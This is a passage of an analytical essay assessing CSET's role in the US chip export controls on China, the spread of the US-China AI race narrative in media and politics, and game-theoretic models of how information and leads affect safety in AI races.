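The case for a large CSET role is fairly strong. Its researchers published a plan to restrict chipmaking equipment, and within two years some of them were working in the White House, turning a version of it into a rule. Allen, who works for a different think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on AI were the two most influential institutions outside government on these policies.

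The Trump administration had started restricting China's access to chip technology before CSET published anything about chips. In 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, which required American suppliers to get a license to sell to it. This did much less damage than officials had promised, because companies argued that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to close that gap and stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

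Chhabra told ChinaTalk that he had inherited work from Matt Pottinger, an adviser on Trump's NSC, and praised the actions Pottinger took in 2018 and 2019. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* credits Trump with identifying the problem of chipmaking equipment in 2019, though a right-leaning group has some reason to be generous to him. CSET also knew that the government had already begun to act. Its survey of American policy, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, described the government as "now tightening" controls on both chips and the inputs for making them.

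Other groups outside government were also interested in chip controls. In October 2020, *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton 2020) reviewed the controls on chipmaking equipment for China Tech Threat, a group Layton had co-founded to seek tougher policies. It came out six months after Khan and Flynn's main paper, so it may reflect CSET's influence as easily as independent interest. The October 2022 controls also had support from both parties in Congress, and many Republicans wanted stricter ones, but this doesn't prove that those supporters would have designed the same policy themselves.

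The Trump administration's actions were also narrower. They targeted particular companies or ASML's best machine, and none of them stopped ordinary Chinese businesses from buying Nvidia's AI chips. The October 2022 controls required officials to believe, before ChatGPT made the idea popular, that computing power would largely decide who led in AI. McGuire described the plan as combining the work of analysts outside government, who had noticed the chokepoint, with that of the Trump administration, which had shown that the law allowed Washington to use it.

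Without CSET, the US still seems very likely to have imposed some further controls on Chinese chipmaking. A ban on selling advanced AI chips to anyone in China seems much less certain in 2022, given how hard the Treasury resisted, but quite likely a year or two later, once AI was widely discussed. If so, CSET mainly brought the controls forward and made them better targeted. Even a year's delay would have mattered, because Chinese companies could have used it to buy H100s.

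This is a judgment, and more interviews would not settle it. Participants can establish the order of events, who argued with whom, and what they remember wanting, but they can't observe what their colleagues would have done without them, and they have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own importance. Accounts also change with the setting. Asked in October 2022 why the rule had come out that month, Estevez said "the timing just worked out, frankly." Former officials speaking anonymously later mentioned the crisis over Taiwan.

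Documents would help more, especially early drafts of the rule and the strategy paper from the summer of 2021. But officials kept the scale of the plan secret to prevent China from learning of it, and the bureau cited urgency as its reason for not seeking public comments in advance. The bureau cites its own earlier rules and an intelligence assessment in the rule's background section, but no think tanks. That is weak evidence against CSET's influence, because officials influenced by a report don't usually cite it in a regulation.

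### The reports and the people

Open Philanthropy funded both research and a team of researchers at CSET, and the two had different effects. The equipment restrictions owe a good deal to the research. They follow the logic of CSET's papers, and the argument that China would struggle to replace foreign machines was useful in the dispute with the Treasury. The ban on AI chips can't have come from the papers in the same way, because CSET advised against such a ban in them. People with CSET's expertise, who shared its conviction that computing power matters most, came to support the ban after they joined the government and saw how easily China's military evaded narrower rules.

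Some of these people would probably have joined the administration even without CSET. Matheny had run a research agency for the intelligence community and sat on the commission. Chhabra had worked on a Brookings project with Rush Doshi, who also joined Biden's NSC, so he had relevant connections outside CSET. Buchanan was a professor at Georgetown. Khan is the most likely exception, because he built his public reputation on chips through his work for CSET.

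They might still have achieved less if they had been appointed separately. CSET gave them time to work out a shared plan before they had power, and its former director could then hire a colleague whose work he knew. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that people with both technical depth and the skill to operate in government are very hard to find. He also said that having staff who work only on technology competition makes a real difference, because otherwise the only officials in the discussion are those concerned with trade or diplomacy. He was describing his own former job, but the dispute with the Treasury suggests he is right.

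This kind of influence is powerful, but a funder can't easily steer it. Open Philanthropy could read CSET's papers before renewing its grant, but it had no such way to review what CSET's former staff were planning inside the White House, where the NSC settled on its approach that same summer. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that in government he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." Government officials should work that way, but it also means the foundation had helped prepare people for a policy it had no power to choose.

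### Critics of the foundation's network

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) summarized the report as describing covert influence by an organization with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Washington's attention to AI's long-term risks and away from other problems. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute, a separate nonprofit. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later noted that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at CSET.

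Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was independent. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* quotes him as saying that Horizon began the fellowship as a consultant to the foundation and remained one until it could set up its own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in selecting, training or placing them.

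The forum post *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* collects several more articles on this network by Politico's Brendan Bordelon. In December 2023 he reported that RAND, by then led by Matheny, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had shaped the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order on AI, as VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* recounts. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) includes a RAND spokesman's response that the organization's purpose is to study important subjects and share the results.

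These stories show that the foundation's money supported many people close to power. Calling the influence covert seems unfair in CSET's case, since the foundation published its grants and CSET names its donors. The critics in Politico also thought the network made officials worry too much about distant catastrophes, which is nearly the opposite of the charge that CSET helped make them worry too much about China.

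Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, made a different accusation in a 2024 letter to federal agencies. He wrote that AI companies were using borrowed staff to shape policy from the inside for their own benefit, and he named Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner pursued this in April 2026, pointing out that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules, and that Trump had used the same hiring law to bring in AI experts.

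The dates suggest that this investment didn't produce the policy. CSET's researchers made their case in chip papers published between December 2019 and January 2021, before Anthropic raised the money. The investment could still have given people in the network a financial reason to defend the controls later. Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The Examiner also wrote that the Trump administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports," but the administration withdrew a later rule on worldwide sales of AI chips, and the October 2022 controls stayed in force.

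The chip industry attacked the policy and its supporters' competence more than their funding. Five people told The Wire China that in private meetings, Nvidia's representatives had dismissed advocates of the controls as dumb or uninformed, and an NSC official called the company's lobbying a "scorched-earth campaign." Nvidia says the controls enriched Huawei and weakened American leadership "without a single benefit in return." The company has a lot of money at stake, but Flynn had made the same warning at CSET in 2020 that Nvidia makes now, that the controls would build up a Chinese competitor.

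## Who spread the race narrative, and how it has been measured

CSET influenced the chip controls through a handful of people whose jobs and papers are on record. Its influence on how Americans talk about AI is harder to trace because many others were talking about AI too. The most useful measurements come from CSET, the organization whose influence is in question.

### What CSET counted

CSET's researchers tried twice to measure the narrative. For *Mainframes*, published in August 2020, they searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, and sorted the uses by purpose. Most were meant to explain the state of the world, while a growing share were meant to motivate a change or criticize the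 frame itself. In the United States, people in the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used the frame to motivate a change.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) widened the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 sources in LexisNexis, a commercial news archive, from 2012 to 2020. To find the race frame, a program searched for mentions of AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race," "rivalry," "Sputnik" and "superiority." It used other lists of terms to find three more frames: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207 used at least one of the four frames.

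| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year the share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

In 2020 the competition frame was about as common as the other three combined. But more than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four frames, so the race narrative seems to have been a minor theme.

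That conclusion is premature, because many articles in the archive had no reason to mention an arms race. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, supplied 28 percent of the AI articles, and such releases are a poor measure of opinion in Washington. In Politico, which many officials read, the competition frame accounted for 32 of the 42 uses of any frame. The New York Times used the killer robots frame slightly more often than the competition frame, 121 times to 105.

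The search also missed many articles. Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 articles and found six that the program should have counted as using a frame. If the rest of the archive was similar, the program missed roughly 3,000 articles, nearly as many as it found. LexisNexis also lacked The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post.

A bigger problem for judging CSET is that the competition frame includes rivalry between companies as well as rivalry with China. Google appeared in the competition articles more often than any other organization. About 30 percent of the frame's uses were in three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire), where the rival is more likely to be another software company than the Chinese government. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that later researchers separate competition between states from companies' competition for talent.

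### Before and after January 2019

The figures for 2020 are enough for a rough check on whether competition language became more common after CSET opened. If 728 uses were 1.3 percent of the year's AI articles, there were about 56,000 such articles. That leaves about 69,600 articles and 974 uses for the previous eight years:

2012–2019: 974 ÷ 69,600 ≈ 1.4%

2020: 728 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 1.3%

The frame's share in 2020, when CSET published most of its early chip papers, was about the same as its average before then. It had peaked in 2015, fallen, and then leveled off. The number of uses grew quickly, with 43 percent of the nine-year total coming in 2020, but this was because the media were publishing far more about AI in general, an increase for which CSET was hardly responsible.

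The 2015 peak came more than three years before CSET opened. It also came two years before China announced its national AI plan, so it can't have been a reaction to that plan, and it may have had little to do with China. The headlines that CSET's team collected for *Mainframes* are better evidence about the US-China version of the story. Wired wrote in August 2017 that AI was fueling a "new global arms race" between superpowers, The Wall Street Journal ran "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018, and by November 2018 Bloomberg was describing China as winning an AI arms race. That month, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding argued against the narrative in Foreign Affairs, warning of the dangers of treating AI as a zero-sum contest. Two of the three were about to join CSET.

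Imbrie and colleagues noticed that after 2015 specialist outlets used the competition frame less, while general news outlets seemed to converge on it. They suggested that views had hardened among foreign policy specialists and later spread to everyone else. If ideas do spread that way, CSET could have more influence, because a think tank that writes for specialists might affect newspapers years later. But the evidence is thin, since the researchers compared two different sets of publications and didn't follow any idea from one to the other. Their series also stops in 2020, before CSET was two years old, so it couldn't have captured such a slow effect.

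CSET was also measuring a debate it took part in. Six months before *Mainframes* came out, Imbrie had co-written *Agile Alliances*, which advised exploiting hardware chokepoints. Neither study examined whether CSET's own reports used the frame. There is no sign that CSET's involvement distorted the counts, and Imbrie and colleagues published their code so others could check. CSET did understand the danger, since *Mainframes* warned that great powers might neglect investments in safety if they believed they were in an arms race.

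Nobody appears to have continued the series past 2020. Schiff's analysis of 63 federal AI policy documents also covers only 2016 to 2020, and it found little use of events or data that highlight social and ethical concerns. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, but it sorts passages by theme and so doesn't produce a frequency to compare with CSET's. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words from Europe, Britain and the United States and found that a mixture of journey and race metaphors was one of four dominant frames, but did not measure change over time.

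There are many examples from later years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican saying "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence," and senators from both parties saying that America must win. These quotations show that the language was bipartisan by 2025, but not how much more common it had become in those later years, when CSET would have had the most time to affect it.

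### Whether talk of China changes minds

Race talk matters for safety mainly if it makes people less willing to accept precautions. An experiment could test this by showing a message about racing China to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone about AI regulation. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest measurement is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of 2,000 American adults that Zhang and Dafoe published in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, helped pay for the survey. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war.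 The third gave a similar warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on the good of all people.

The nationalist article had little effect on readers' views. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. The control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured only what a nationalist argument adds to a race message. The results therefore don't show that race messages themselves are weak. The questions covered military spending and cooperation with China, but not rules for AI companies.

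The same survey asked each respondent to rate one country's AI research. Of those asked about China, 52 percent rated its research above average or best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those asked about the United States. Zhang and Dafoe published this in January 2019, the month CSET began work, so Americans already rated China highly without CSET's help. They still do, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). People who name China as the more advanced country outnumber those who name the United States by three to one, though many aren't sure, and 43 percent call American leadership in AI extremely or very important.

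Other experiments are less relevant to the question. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage the use of a new technology, and varied who owned it. Support for an advanced technology averaged 3.5 if it was domestic and 2.6 if it belonged to a competitor. This pilot study is about distrust of foreign products and doesn't show whether fear of a foreign rival makes people want fewer rules at home.

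Pollsters have asked directly about the trade-off between regulating AI and staying ahead of China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. When forced to choose, a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans favored regulation on those terms than opposed it. An earlier survey by the same company found that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. TIME reported a poll in which large majorities doubted that competition with China justified racing ahead without regulation.

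These results make it doubtful that the race narrative has persuaded the public to give up on safety rules. But none of these polls had a comparison group that answered without hearing about China, so they can't show how much mentioning China reduced support. Another pollster, America's New Majority Project, concluded that the threat of China leading can soften support for restrictions, although 66 percent of its respondents still preferred to limit rapid development. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself, but most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.

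Lawmakers may respond differently from voters, and lobbyists seem to think they do. According to Responsible Statecraft, the technology investor Marc Andreessen said that policymakers he met in Washington favored regulating AI until he mentioned China, and then wanted American companies to win. He has a motive to exaggerate his persuasiveness, but his account does describe the effect that the missing experiment would test.

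### The industry's use of the story

China gave the narrative its most important push in July 2017, when its State Council announced the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Some Americans took this as the start of a new technological contest, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020). The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the moment to the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch.

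The last two examples come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article based on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They argue that technology companies used the race narrative to get contracts and avoid regulation. In 2018, before CSET existed, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

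Defense companies had their own reasons to talk about China. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. CSET had estimated in 2019 that the two governments were spending similar amounts, though Wang may have been using newer figures or counting a different kind of spending. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI was also improving quickly in those years, so Wang's warnings may have had little to do with the increase.

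In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 used the argument against the bill, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI." Opponents also made economic arguments about innovation, so nobody can say how much the references to China mattered. The following year, as Lawfare reported, advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand."

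This is the clearest route from competitive language to weaker precautions, and CSET had little to do with it. Toner rebutted this argument in 2023. The companies also had a financial interest in opposing testing requirements, and could have invoked competition with China without a think tank's help.

People on opposite sides of the debate over chip controls both describe a race with China. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country." Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, agrees that the most advanced chips should stay controlled but wants to spread American technology abroad. Nvidia goes further and argues that America wins by selling. People who believe in a race can therefore disagree about what to do, and an official's talk of a race is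 very weak evidence of whose advice that official has taken.

The Transformer article mentions CSET twice, once as one of the places where designers of the October 2022 controls had worked together, and once with Eric Schmidt, the Special Competitive Studies Project and RAND, who "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking. According to the article, some officials came to believe after ChatGPT that human-level AI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

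That belief is closer to the concerns of AI safety funders than to CSET's early chip papers, which focused on weapons, surveillance and supply chains. Amodei took his idea of an alliance of democracies that outpaces its rivals from a RAND draft, and Open Philanthropy also funded RAND. Safety philanthropy as a whole may therefore bear more responsibility than CSET for the "first to AGI" version of the race.

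Transformer discloses a conflict of interest, since Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and also supports the center where the article's author is a resident journalist. Readers might suspect it of blaming companies to protect the foundation's other grantees, though the article names both the foundation and CSET, and other critics had already reached a similar view of the companies. In 2019, the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power, flagged the arms-race narrative and identified the industry and the defense establishment as its loudest proponents. He and Heeks put more of the blame on governments and "policy pundits" who treat AI as a matter of national security, a description that fits some of CSET's work.

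### A dangerous fiction, or a fair description

In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Cambridge University researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI started out as fiction and in important ways still is. In his view, China's approach to AI doesn't look like an attempt to win such a race, and the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He calls the fiction dangerous because it might come true. If Beijing concludes that Washington is racing for permanent superiority, it may decide to race as well.

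The Transformer article cites Chinese policy as evidence for this. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Chinese developers also spend far less. Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

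The spending gap is the weakest part of this case. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they might want to race but be unable to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories in those conditions. American export controls helped create them. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and William Hannas's team at CSET believes that China is pursuing it aggressively by other routes.

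Many people think "race" is the right word. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes a race that keeps intensifying and could determine the future of global innovation. Rosen had just attended a House hearing on chip smuggling and China's attempts to take American technology. On a conference panel broadcast by the China podcast Sinica, one participant said "rivalry" was the right word because both sides believe it is. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America replied that rivalry "serves specific actors and specific interests." Both answers can be correct, since a company can profit from describing a real rival.

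People disagree less about the competition when it is over something specific. China said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, its military buys AI systems, and its companies compete for customers abroad. It is accurate to call this competition, and most of what CSET wrote before 2025 was about competition in this sense. There is much less support for the stronger claim that both governments are racing toward a single finish line and that the winner will dominate. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole are more focused on "several different AI races," such as making models more efficient. American policy now reflects the stronger claim. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the Trump administration's 2025 action plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one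 victor.

A little evidence suggests that this language has already done harm in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the action plan came out, and a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported secondhand, but it describes the mechanism Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

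### How much of the narrative could be CSET's

CSET can't have started the narrative, which was in major newspapers by 2017 and 2018. How much it contributed later is harder to estimate, but *Contending Frames* offers a clue. Imbrie and colleagues sorted the organizations mentioned in competition articles by type. Companies made up about 56 percent of the mentions, US government bodies about 17 percent, and universities and nonprofits together 7.6 percent. CSET was one of many organizations in that last group and existed for only the last two of the nine years covered, so its share of the mentions must have been very small.

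Mentions are an imperfect measure of CSET's influence, because a senator quoted by a reporter may be repeating something from a CSET briefing. CSET's influence was also concentrated among officials who work on technology, and it probably did a lot to spread the belief among them that chips would decide the contest. Even so, the Chinese government's own announcements, the Pentagon, both parties in Congress and some of the world's richest companies all supported the race narrative. Without CSET, there would probably have been at most a few percent less race talk in the American media.

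CSET may have contributed more to the race narrative through its influence on policy than through its own words. The October 2022 export controls gave journalists a real conflict to report, and each new rule, smuggling case and Chinese response since then has produced more stories about a race. To the extent that CSET hastened those controls, some of that coverage follows from its work, including articles that never mention it. Imbrie and colleagues' code is still public, so someone could run it on articles published since 2020 and count how many of the competition articles are about chips.

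## What formal models say about informing and slowing a rival

CSET helped American officials understand Chinese AI better and design controls to slow it. Neither is certain to make a race safer. Game theorists have modeled both. They assume each competitor wants to win but also wants to avoid a shared disaster, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

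### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

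A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much a team minds someone else winning. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by going just below *s* − *D*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when:

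*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*

So the leader chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the follower would cut its own precautions and win. A lower level would add risk without benefiting the leader.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
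| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |

Doubling the lead lets the leader be twice as careful, much as Karnofsky hoped a lead might. But if enmity doubles too, the gain disappears. If enmity doubles and the lead grows only by half, the race becomes more dangerous than before.

The leader's caution depends on what the follower would risk to overtake it, so the relevant enmity is the follower's. Chip controls reduce what China can build, but they may also increase its enmity by convincing Beijing that an American victory would be worse than it had thought. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

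### Knowing more about a rival

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know different amounts. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is low, cutting corners matters more than skill, and when it is high, skill matters more. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Maximum capability 0.5 | Maximum capability 3 |
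|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 8% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 16% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. If a team already knows its own capability, learning its rival's can raise or lower the danger, depending on how much skill matters. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the danger comes mainly from races in which both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. If skill matters a lot, two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak, so in the right-hand column full information is more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability.

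But these are averages over every possible gap, and a report on China corrects a belief about one actual gap. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that nobody is mistaken, but their formula can still show the effect of a mistake if the follower knows the true gap and can predict the leader's choice. In the first case in the earlier table, the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise from 60 to 80 percent. Correcting that mistake makes everyone safer, which is the best theoretical case for CSET's work lowering estimates of Chinese capability.

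A leader can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate its lead. If it thinks its lead is 0.4, it will choose a safety level of 0.8, and the follower can then win with a level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster is about 40 percent, lower than if the leader had known its true lead, but the leader loses the race. An official might accept that result, but only if they cared more about caution than about who wins.

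### Luck, and how clear the path is

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a paper that Open Philanthropy helped fund, added a measure of luck called decisiveness, or *m*. A state's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in performance))

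Here exp is the exponential function, and performance means capability minus safety. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 98 percent of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the older one and gives *D*/*e* again.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information makes the race safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6, and safer for each to know only its own when *m* is above 6. When luck plays a large part, states that learn they are evenly matched gain little by cutting corners, and states that learn they are far apart can still relax.

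Nobody can measure *m* for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will think *m* is high when they are sure how to reach the goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish first.

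CSET's research could therefore have had two opposing effects. Its estimate of Chinese spending corrected a belief about the gap between the two countries. Officials also learned from its chip papers that compute strongly affects who leads, and so, in effect, that the way to take the lead is known. An official who accepts both findings may feel less threatened by China today but still see more reason to hurry.

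Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of false beliefs with the same missile gap that Toner, Xiao and Ding cited. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States built missiles quickly. When it learned its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the American total was over 1,000. An accurate and believable count of Soviet missiles might have prevented some of this buildup.

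Their example of harmful knowledge is Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite program. He changed his mind once everyone could see how far the Soviet program had come, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later. These stories illustrate the model but don't test it, because they involve the same two governments in the same year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a false rumor about missiles from the effect of a real satellite.

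Results on information are mixed in newer models too. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verifying a rival's progress slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one side might break away. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay between a company building a system and its rivals learning what it can do. A think tank that works from public budgets and contracts can do little to shorten that delay, since it can't see inside a laboratory either.

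### A laggard that still has a chance

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a wider lead is harmful only if enmity rises with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that a wider lead can be harmful even without a rise in enmity. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology, moving through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. At the third level the technology is completely safe, which gives states a reason to wait.

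Whether a gap is safer than a tie depends mostly on enmity multiplied by the laggard's chance of winning with the cruder technology it already has. If the product is very low, both states wait for the safe version. If it is somewhat higher, the laggard waits, but both states will take some risk if they draw level, so a gap is safer than a tie. If it is high, the laggard gambles on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understands better, so a tie is safer than a gap.

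This effect is absent from the older model because a follower there knows for certain whether it can win. When luck affects the outcome, a state that is behind but not hopelessly behind has the strongest reason to gamble. A control that gives the US a small lead by pushing China from level to slightly behind could therefore raise the risk, while one that pushed China very far behind would lower it.

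Stafford and colleagues mention American chip controls in their introduction, but they warn against drawing general policy advice from the model. They prove the reversal only under certain conditions, including that careful deployment is very unlikely to cause a disaster. They also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several. Throughout the model, more enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

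*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence that people behave this way. In the experiment, 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. A more reliable finding was that players took risks after seeing their opponent do so. Neither of the two preregistered hypotheses was supported, setbacks harmed only the player who took the risk, and the players were individuals, not governments. The experiment makes it more believable that a frustrated laggard would take risks, but it is weak evidence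 of how Beijing would act.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that making AI modestly safer can tempt states into using a version they would otherwise have left alone. In one example with low enmity, each use of the most powerful version has some chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is below about 17 percent, both states always use it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard prefers to wait, and above 20 percent, the leader waits as well. The warning does not apply once the technology is safe enough, or when enmity is so high that the states would have used it anyway.

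Fear of the technology restrains both states in that example. It does the same in a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where each of two states either pauses or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. States that are nearly level both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very damaging. If the gap is wide, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the dangers they perceive, not the real ones. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and so have a stake in showing that a pause is realistic. But if the paper is right, CSET's guides to AI accidents could do as much to slow a race as its research on China, provided officials in both countries believe the guides.

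### Where the United States and China don't fit

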